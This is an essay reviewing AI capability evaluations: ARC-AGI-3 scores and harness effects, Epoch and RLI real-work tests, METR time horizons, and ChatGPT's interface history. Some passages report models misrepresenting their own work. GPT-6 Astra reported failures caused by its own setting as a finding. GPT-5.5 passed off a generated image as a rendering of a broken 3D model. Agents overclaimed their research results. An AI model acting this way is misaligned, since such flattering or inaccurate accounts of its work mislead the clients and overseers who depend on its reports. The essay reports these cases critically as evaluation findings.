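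In the adapter, at "max", Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games.

People still cost far less. The $18,817 run comes to about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition concerns learning from little experience, so the higher cost does not invalidate Astra's result, but Astra is "more efficient than humans" only in the number of actions it takes.

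### The comparison that spread

While OpenAI was announcing an "AGI era", many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains why this comparison is false and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a better harness.

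The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, since both models played the semi-private games through the Standard harness. The gap between the models is therefore 55 points, and the other 37 points separate Astra's best results in the two harnesses. This division isn't exact, because a harness can help one model more than another. For example, the two settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. Still, changing the model and changing the harness both had large effects, and Astra was far better than Sol at these games even without the adapter.

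### Claude Opus 5 and the harness from NVIDIA

Several groups also separately built harnesses that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to nearly 100%. TNW credits NVIDIA with one, and Strands Agents describes its own in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

NVIDIA used AVO, an agent it had first applied to writing fast code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of its work, and a supervising program redirects it when it stops making progress. With Opus 5 it scored 100% and completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, an earlier harness whose design NVIDIA partly followed, had completed the same levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, scored 99.95% with a harness that saves every board to a file and lets the model search the file and run code. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

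These scores all come from the public games. The 30.2% comes from the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning setting. NVIDIA itself warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. Public scores are also riskier evidence because designers can study the games while building their systems. To show this, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. AVO had to work out the rules by playing, so its result is much more impressive than a replay. But Astra's two scores are better evidence of what a harness can do, because both used the same model and the same private games.

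### Testing the model or the system

ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

At the launch in March, ARC Prize had intended to publish official scores only for models without a special harness, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence without counting the ingenuity of the people who had written software for it. It cited an experiment in which researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games. A harness from Duke University supplied a strategy that suited some games but not others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35.

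OpenAI argues that a harness without these features is not neutral either. Its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products keep that reasoning available, so a test that deletes it measures a configuration that ChatGPT users never encounter. OpenAI could have added that ARC Prize's human testers remembered why they had made their last move. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same conditions as far as possible, and in this respect the adapter comes closer than the Standard harness.

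The Standard harness does give the model a way to remember. Its instructions say that the model's entire reply will be available on the next turn, so the model can write down whatever it needs. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under these conditions. Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone, which suggests that Sol's low score was partly due to poor use of notes. Deciding what to record is a useful ability in any long job. But a low score under these conditions does not show that a model is bad at learning games, since a person forced to forget every thought between moves might also play badly.

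Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system. They compare crediting a model with the gains from its harness to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent, but they also observe that the brain has connected parts with different functions. The calculator analogy fits some harnesses well, such as PRO-LONG, in which ARC Prize also ran Astra. PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code, and for tu93 Astra built programs to search the maze, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no computer to program and no notepad. The analogy fits retained reasoning badly, because people can remember what they were thinking without a tool.

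Chollet makes a different distinction. According to Noqta, he rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" for official scores but accepts general settings open to every API customer. The best reason for this rule is that general features are more likely to help with unfamiliar tasks. The Duke harness did not carry over from one game to another, while the adapter worked across the semi-private games and uses features that OpenAI also uses for coding. A claim about general intelligence depends more on whether an improvement carries over to new tasks than on whether it comes from the model or the software.

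### Changing only the tool interface

The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in what they let a model remember. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) made a much smaller change in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. They gave six models the same possible actions in two formats: a command line, where the model types short commands, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which presents each action as a named tool with labelled fields to fill in. The same software carried out the actions in both cases.

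One of their three environments was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Some of the success rates were as follows.

| Model | Command line | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3% | 95.5% |

The numbers in the Qwen names are parameter counts in billions. The 14B model did best of the three with the command line but worst with MCP tools, where the smallest model did best. Neither interface was better overall, and in a simulated web shop the 14B model scored five points higher with MCP tools than with the command line. Running every model through one interface, as ARC Prize does in its Standard harness, makes the conditions equal, but the models might rank differently with another interface.

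Shi and colleagues also compared 2,004 pairs of runs and found that the model's behaviour diverged in 94.3% of them, usually early on. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because two runs through the same interface can also diverge. Their repair experiment is more informative. Gemini-2.5-Flash first chose an action, then expressed it in the required format. If the format was wrong, the model could correct only the format. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. Some of the original failures had therefore come from expressing a reasonable choice badly.

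Sometimes the interface withholds information that no model could supply. Suppose the shop owner's agent orders 50 boxes of stock, and the supplier's server accepts the order but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only that the request timed out, which is also what it would see if the order had failed. If $O(s)$ is what the agent observes when the true state is $s$, then

$$O(s_{\text{ordered}})=O(s_{\text{not ordered}})$$

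Ordering again is right in one case and wasteful in the other. A clever agent might be good at guessing which case it is in, but it cannot be sure. The supplier could solve the problem by letting the agent look up the order, or by ignoring a second request with the same order number.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested such improvements on three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with the task and the failure held fixed. Safeguards against repeated actions reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points. When a connection broke partway through a job, agents that could resume the job recovered in all 72 matched comparisons, while agents without that option never did. A way to check the final result reduced false reports of success or failure by 28 points, though the reduction varied widely between models. Wang caused the failures deliberately in simulated services, so the figures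 show how much the interface matters when a failure occurs, not how often failures occur in practice.

In Wang's experiments, a model without the right interface had no way to get the missing information. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, by contrast, Sol could have saved its reasoning in its notes, so its failure there is some evidence about the model as well as the harness.

### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

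By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed three companies above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. A selection shows how unevenly the rest had followed.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
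| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which comes from the Standard harness. Comparing entries without checking which harness each one used can therefore repeat the false comparison from September.

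The leading models have now saturated ARC-AGI-3, eight months after the best score was 0.5%. It still separates smaller models that score similarly on the earlier versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Grok 4.7 by almost 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 but scored lower on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it kept to this when Astra succeeded, with Knoop telling readers that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire, but the games cover a narrow range of skills. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always gets the same response. Someone who starts a business or cares for a patient has to deal with changing conditions and often decide what would count as success.

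A test like this is better at ruling AGI out than at establishing it. Every leading model scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve, which was good evidence of a gap between the models and people, although Sol's later results suggest that the harness exaggerated it. A score of 100% removes that evidence but doesn't show that there are no other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that the whole ARC series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle more than general intelligence.

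ARC Prize has now replaced its test twice after models caught up. Critics could suspect it of moving the goalposts, but since the start of ARC-AGI-3 it has described its target as the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, which changes as models improve. Replacing tests would be unreasonable only if no result could ever satisfy ARC Prize. It could avoid that by saying in advance which range of tests, passed under which conditions, would be enough.

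In April the technical report said that reasoning models depended on knowledge of a subject and on training in which a computer could check their answers exactly, and that they had limited ability to cope with new domains. Astra then learned 55 private games with no instructions and very few actions. This is still strong evidence that it can learn this kind of game while playing, unless it had trained on many close imitations or the semi-private games had leaked through earlier tests. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and come up with open-ended innovations, which a player can't show in a game with a fixed way to win.

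## Giving models real work

Most paid work has no fixed criteria for success. A manager who asks for a chart or a research report could not list in advance everything that would make it good, but can usually tell when a draft is unusable. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a direct way to test a claim of AGI is to give models such work and judge the results as an employer would.

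### Epoch's own tasks

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. Human graders marked the results against the standard for Epoch's employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

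In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an earlier round that Epoch ran in October. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task, without human help. Graders used a rubric listing requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

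The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on Epoch's work, although Astra led on the index by 169 to 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra was the more capable model at 99%. A month later, two models that tied on the index scored 17 points apart on the work. The index still separates strong models from much weaker ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models will do Epoch's work better.

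Some of the 17 points may be luck. If 11 tasks count equally, scoring zero on one that would otherwise have earned full marks lowers the average by nine points, and a model with only one attempt can't recover. The choice of work matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, the reverse of Epoch's order. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they want to track the fields in which the best models will have the most impact. In Majumdar's terms, they and Epoch used different weights μ.

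The verdict also depends on the human standard used. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, but no model reached employee level on any task. OpenAI's Charter does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards", which is compatible with Epoch's result if the industry's standard is lower than Epoch's. Fortune (2026) reported a similar effect in an MIT study, where the models' probability of success never exceeded 50% when graders required a "superior" score of 9.

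### What 65% of a rubric is worth

A draft that meets 65% of the requirements does not save 65% of the labour. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected every one of these drafts or sent it back for revision. Whoever revises a draft must first find its faults, which may mean checking the parts that are right as well.

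A model can get a high score on a task's requirements and still have a pass rate near zero. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. This rises to 14% of the time at 82% per requirement, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Real requirements are not independent, since a misunderstanding at the start can spoil several at once. But the pattern suggests that a model could produce drafts that need repair for a long time, then become able to do the whole task fairly suddenly.

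Epoch has already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If testers drop each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore does not mean that models can do none of Epoch's work.

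### Office tasks and freelance projects

One research group's work is a narrow sample of the economy, and OpenAI's GDPval covers many more occupations. Professionals wrote its tasks, some of which come with dozens of reference files, and experts compare each model's result with a professional's. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Taken alone, this looks like AGI by a definition that requires only matching people at most office work.

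The same GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built this test from freelance work. The Decoder counts 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include 3D models, architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare the model's files with those of the paid professional, and the model succeeds if its work is at least as good. Both tests use a professional's work as the baseline, so the gap between the scores must come mostly from the kinds of task and the software the models had to operate.

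Later models have done much better on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects. The previous best was 4.2%. However, the researchers also improved the harness, so the gains over earlier scores could come from the models, the harness or both. The comparison of Sol with Astra on ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress in the models because both ran in the new harness, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, to allow for Fable's higher price per token.

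Those budgets are well below the average human fee of $600, but a client may not save money if most attempts fail. Spending the full $150 on each of the 240 projects would cost $36,000 and produce 38 acceptable results, or about $950 each, and the client would still have to pay someone to find the acceptable ones. The true figure is lower than $950 because many runs did not reach the $150 limit.

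Another test, Agents' Last Exam, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Its designers at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in The College Fix, found that agents could do "a meaningful fraction of professional tasks". Every agent, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. Agents should score low on the hardest tasks, so this result is less informative than the RLI's 15.8%. Both results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

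Models also have some room to improve on new tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% when the test launched in early November 2026. But a low score on a test designed to be difficult for the best models is weak evidence about most work, just as parity on GDPval was weak evidence about freelance design. Deciding whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work would require sampling tasks in proportion to their value, and no two of these tests use the same method for that.

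### Missing context, access and instructions

Defenders of the models often reply that a failure at work may have little to do with ability. Epoch AI gives the example of emails, which people mostly still write themselves even though each takes only minutes. A person who replies in ten minutes is drawing on months of experience. A model cannot answer an enquiry about a job without being told whether the recipient is interested or free to talk, and it cannot follow up a conversation it has no record of.

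Epoch's work study deals with much of this by giving each model a new employee's background and accounts. The RLI supplies the client's brief and input files, and its researchers took more care than most with tools and time. They ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that the models' developers sell, and let them operate a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. A project could run for up to 24 hours. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. Even with this setup, Fable 5 failed on five projects in six.

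Some mistakes also occur when the model has all the information it needs. For one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setting had caused them. More background about Epoch would not have helped, because Astra already had access to both the setting and the empty answers.

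An earlier experiment at Epoch tested whether feedback can make up for unclear instructions. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for a newsletter article and asked for a draft. Ho then sent about 40 comments in two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but introduced new errors, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and acknowledged that more effort could have improved the results, so they are a lower bound on what a model of early 2026 could do.

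None of these studies gives models the knowledge an employee gains in a year. A new employee can ask a colleague what the last report looked like, see what the editor changed and do better next time, while Epoch's models worked alone and had one attempt. The results are therefore good evidence that the models could not take over these tasks unaided on their first day, but weaker evidence about a system that has saved notes from months of corrections. The training period in Ng's version of the Turing test would be one way to test such a system.

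### Polished work with hidden faults

An employer can judge work only by examining it, and an AI model can improve the work's appearance more easily than its substance. One client in the RLI wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

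Ho found a similar fault in prose. Opus 4.5's draft looked acceptable at first, but it included the claim that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity partly because the subject had received less public attention. A reader who did not know the data would have had no reason to doubt this, but Ho could find no justification for it in the material.

Blind grading addresses part of this problem. In GDPval, experts compare the two pieces of work without being told which one came from a model. Unless they recognise the model's style, they cannot mark its work down for being written by a machine, or make allowances because they are impressed that a machine wrote it. Polish can still influence them, because GDPval's graders can count structure, style and format alongside correctness. That is reasonable, since clients pay for presentation too, but a well-presented result can win despite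 a mistake that the grader did not look for.

To find hidden faults, a grader has to inspect the work and know how to do it. Catching the bathroom picture meant opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at the shapes. The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by having an AI agent do this. The researchers adjusted the agent until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The agent is useful for comparing models because it ranked them in nearly the right order, but its pass rates were two to three times too high.

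The researchers' explanation is that the judge, like the worker, is poor at operating professional software. In November, Epoch found a related weakness in models, which preferred their own output to better work by people. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that grading gets harder as models become more capable. An expert can check an hour's work fairly quickly, but a mistake in a month's work may take days to find.

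Some research tasks avoid the problem because the tester can measure the result directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best methods achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. A persuasive write-up could not raise that figure, because it was based on the newly trained model's performance.

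### Time horizons and reliability

Another way to describe models' ability to do real work is by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take that person eight hours, though the model itself may finish one in 20 minutes.

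METR's original study used 170 tasks in software and research. People with relevant skills did the tasks so that METR could estimate how long each one takes, and the models then attempted them too. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at more of the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve gives the probability of success as

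$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

METR chooses the values of $h$ and $k$ that best fit the model's successes and failures. At $t=h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The value of $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate $q$, rearranging the formula gives the horizon

$$t_q=h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/k}$$

The table applies this to three imaginary models. All have a 50% horizon of eight hours, which is about what Ho expected of the best models by the end of 2026.

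| Required success rate | Steep curve ($k=2$) | Medium curve ($k=1$) | Shallow curve ($k=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 53 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The three models have the same 50% horizon, but one would be far more useful than the others to an employer who needed work to be right nine times in ten. The bottom row is also the least reliable. To measure a 99% success rate, testers need hundreds of short tasks and almost no marking errors, because a task with a wrong answer key looks the same as a failure by the model. The 50% point is easier to estimate because successes and failures are both common there.

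Which success rate matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can detect it. The shop owner can run a repaired script on last week's sales and see whether the total is right. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, so a 50% horizon is informative for this kind of job. It is much less informative for a research report whose mistakes are hard to spot, because nobody knows which attempt to keep. Attempts are also often not independent, since a model that misinterprets a task once may do so every time.

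The curve also works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is roughly true of coding. On the RLI, however, success did not fall as human time increased, and if anything rose slightly. That puts $k$ at or below zero, where the formula gives no meaningful horizon. A musician may quickly transcribe a piece of music that a model cannot, even if the model can finish hours of a programmer's work in minutes. The MIT researchers also found a surprisingly flat slope for text-based tasks from many occupations.

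Even where the method works, the answer depends on the type of task. In February Ho cited METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to view and operate a screen, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. Ho saw this weakness when ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter page but made up the footnotes. Models have since improved at such work. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40.

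### Tasks and jobs

A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to do a whole job. Ho considered three tasks, which were rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article, and publishing it, and gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each by early 2029. Ho did not expect to be out of work by then, because staff would move on to whatever the models still did badly. For instance, if a model wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff did, the hard part would become listening to the guest and asking a good follow-up.

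Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as "an AI as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Someone could accept Mollick's judgement and still agree with Epoch that no current model can replace one of its researchers.

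## From programmer's tool to chat window to agent

Epoch's graders judged models by checking finished files against a rubric. Most people judge them from a few exchanges with an AI product, and those products have changed greatly since 2020. OpenAI offered its language models first as a service for programmers, then through a chat window and later through a coding agent. In 2022 public opinion of AI rose sharply although OpenAI's model had improved only modestly, and in 2025 a stronger model got a poor reception.

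### GPT-3 for programmers

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API for its GPT-3 models. A programmer sent some text, and the model continued it. Programmers could show it what they wanted with a few examples. To get a French translation, they might type three English sentences with their French versions, then a fourth in English. Simply asking a question could fail. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that these models worked like autocomplete and might respond to a question with more questions.

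Few people saw this for themselves because OpenAI at first admitted only a selection of applicants. It reported tens of thousands of applications in the first few months. Early opinion was mixed. The full headline of the July 2020 article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* also called the model "completely mindless".

### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes.

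The underlying model was not new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) explains that it built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. It then trained the model further in three steps:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Trainers ranked alternative replies to the same message, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
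3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chat model towards replies that the second model scored highly.

OpenAI had used almost the same method for InstructGPT, which it released to programmers in January 2022. The main addition was the dialogue.

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who built ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

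Training on dialogue did change the model's behaviour. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent", and told Patel that it was better at recognising its own limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email when they could not send one. About 30 examples of a model explaining what it could not do were enough to correct this, including for abilities the examples did not cover. Dialogue also made the trainers' job clearer, because people have a good idea of how a helpful assistant would reply. The earlier task of continuing a text in a helpful way had confused them.

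ChatGPT was free, and people could use it without applying for access, programming or providing worked examples. If they got a poor answer, they could ask again in ordinary words.

OpenAI changed the model and the interface at the same time, so nobody can measure how much each contributed to ChatGPT's success. Schulman guessed that a chat window on an instruction-following model released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close", although that model was less reliable about facts. This suggests that access mattered a great deal, but it is one person's recollection, and Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. The benchmarks may also have missed some progress, since working out what a person wants is a useful ability. Still, ChatGPT's builders describe a modest improvement in the model, far smaller than the change in public attention.

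Freethink's *Why ChatGPT feels more “intelligent” than Google Search* explains this impression psychologically. Google Search sends people to pages that other people wrote, so nobody thinks the search bar knows the answer. ChatGPT replies in a single voice without showing where the answer came from, and its text appears gradually, as if someone were typing. The essay notes that ChatGPT passed 100 million users before it had GPT-4, so the excitement did not depend on the stronger model. That is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was enough to generate the excitement, but weak evidence that the conversational style caused it, because ChatGPT was also free and useful. Experiments that change only the presentation can test the explanation more directly.

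### The routing fault at GPT-5's launch

Until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. With GPT-5, the router behind "Auto" mode picked for them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four variants of GPT-5 that the router could choose from, plus an optional "thinking" mode.

The day after the launch, Altman wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduces the whole post, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the same sentence. Altman also promised to adjust how the router chose models, show users which model was answering, and make the thinking mode easier to select by hand.

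The word "seemed" understates the fault. If a router sends a hard question to a weak variant, the user gets a worse answer, which a grader who knew nothing about the product would also mark down. ChatGPT as a system did perform worse that day, even though the models behind it had not changed. Users were right to complain about bad answers, but those answers were poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

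The fault explains only part of the reception. According to Quartz, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the odds of OpenAI having the best AI model at the end of the month from 75% to 14% in an hour on the evening of the launch. They could have been reacting to many things besides the router. OpenAI's livestream had included incorrect performance charts, and many users were angry that GPT-4o, a model they had grown attached to, had disappeared. According to Axios, OpenAI had also raised expectations for years, and GPT-5 was at its best in coding, which produces fewer examples that spread on social media than image generation does. Altman did not say in his post how many messages had gone to the wrong model, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the disappointment the fault caused.

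### The claim that chat windows hide ability

In March 2026, Mollick argued in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* (One Useful Thing) that chat products hide much of what models can do, even when they work as intended. He wrote that most people use chatbots, usually free ones with weaker models. In his view, chatbots are fine for quick questions but bad for real work, because a specific question brings back five paragraphs and several unrequested suggestions.

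Programmers already had a better interface in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic had begun to offer other office workers a similar agent, Claude Cowork, which they could instruct from their phone while it worked on their computer. Mollick asked it to check whether a graph in a presentation was up to date. It searched the computer for newer data and, after Mollick sent a link to a more recent paper, cut out the new graph and put it in the slide. Mollick predicts that each better interface will feel like a leap in ability "even when the models haven't changed".

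One reader replied that such demonstrations were impressive but often useless. The reader could prepare for a meeting from memory in seconds, while an AI briefing would need checking three times. This objection is about whether the agent saves time and does not address Mollick's claim that the agent can do things a chat window would hide.

### The valuation study

Mollick relies on *Precision Proactivity*, a study by Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), for evidence that chat gets in the way. The researchers recruited 38 finance and accounting professionals through a freelance website and analysed the work of 34. Each participant had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks, and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. The company's accounts were synthetic, so they could not have been in the model's training data. Experts then graded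 101 parts of each valuation.

Lepine and colleagues estimated mental load from the transcripts alone, without asking participants how hard the work was or taking physical measurements. "Intrinsic" load is the difficulty of a subtask, and "extraneous" load is avoidable effort. They estimated extraneous load from how poorly ChatGPT's reply matched the part of the valuation the user was working on. The estimate rose, for example, if the user asked how to project cash flows and the reply discussed how to choose similar companies for comparison.

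Work done under higher extraneous load got lower grades, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation, compared with 0.15 points for intrinsic load. Participants got better grades, by about a third of a point per standard deviation, on the parts where they used more of ChatGPT's text. The link between extraneous load and low grades was almost three times as strong among the less experienced participants as among the others, for whom it could be due to chance. Of the specific habits that Lepine and colleagues examined in ChatGPT's replies, switching to a subtask the user had not raised was most closely tied to poor work.

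These results fit Mollick's complaint about sprawling conversations, but they do not show that the chat window caused the poor work. As Lepine and colleagues acknowledge, a difficult subtask might both confuse the participant and lead ChatGPT off the subject. No participant worked without ChatGPT or with a different interface, so the study could not measure the productivity gain that Mollick mentions or show that another interface would have done better. The study was also small and covered only one kind of task.

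The clutter came from users as well as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies scored higher for extraneous load than the users' prompts did, but the difference vanished once Lepine and colleagues accounted for the preceding conversation. People who wrote disorganised prompts tended to keep writing them, and ChatGPT tended to follow their structure without tidying it up.

The replies averaged 404 words, against 34 for the prompts, and the interface is only part of the cause. OpenAI had admitted in 2022 that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. A model trained this way would also write long replies in a new interface unless someone retrained it or told it to be brief. Mollick doubts that much had changed by GPT-5.4, because it too produced "walls of text".

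A direct test would give similar people the same model and task, some with a chat window and some with an agent, and have experts grade the results blind. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the nearest thing so far, a comparison by Yang and colleagues of two products from the AI company Perplexity. On matched tasks, the more independent product did much more of the work and finished sooner than the search product, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. In a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers who got a simpler AI tool, built into their email, meeting and writing software, saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones. Putting AI where people already work may therefore matter less than letting it carry out whole tasks.

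### How many people meet the strongest settings

Mollick has better evidence for his claim that most people use weaker versions. Two days after the post about the router, Altman published figures on the use of reasoning models, which Willison (2025) quotes. Johnston and colleagues later measured Codex use among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex. The table combines both sets of figures.

| Users | What they used | Period | Share of users |
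|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | Reasoning model | Per day, before GPT-5 | Under 1% |
| Free ChatGPT users | Reasoning model | Per day, just after launch | 7% |
| Plus subscribers ($20 a month) | Reasoning model | Per day, before GPT-5 | 7% |
| Plus subscribers ($20 a month) | Reasoning model | Per day, just after launch | 24% |
| Personal accounts, free and paid | Codex | 28 days, mid-2026 | Under 1% |
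| Business accounts | Codex | 28 days, mid-2026 | 17.3% |
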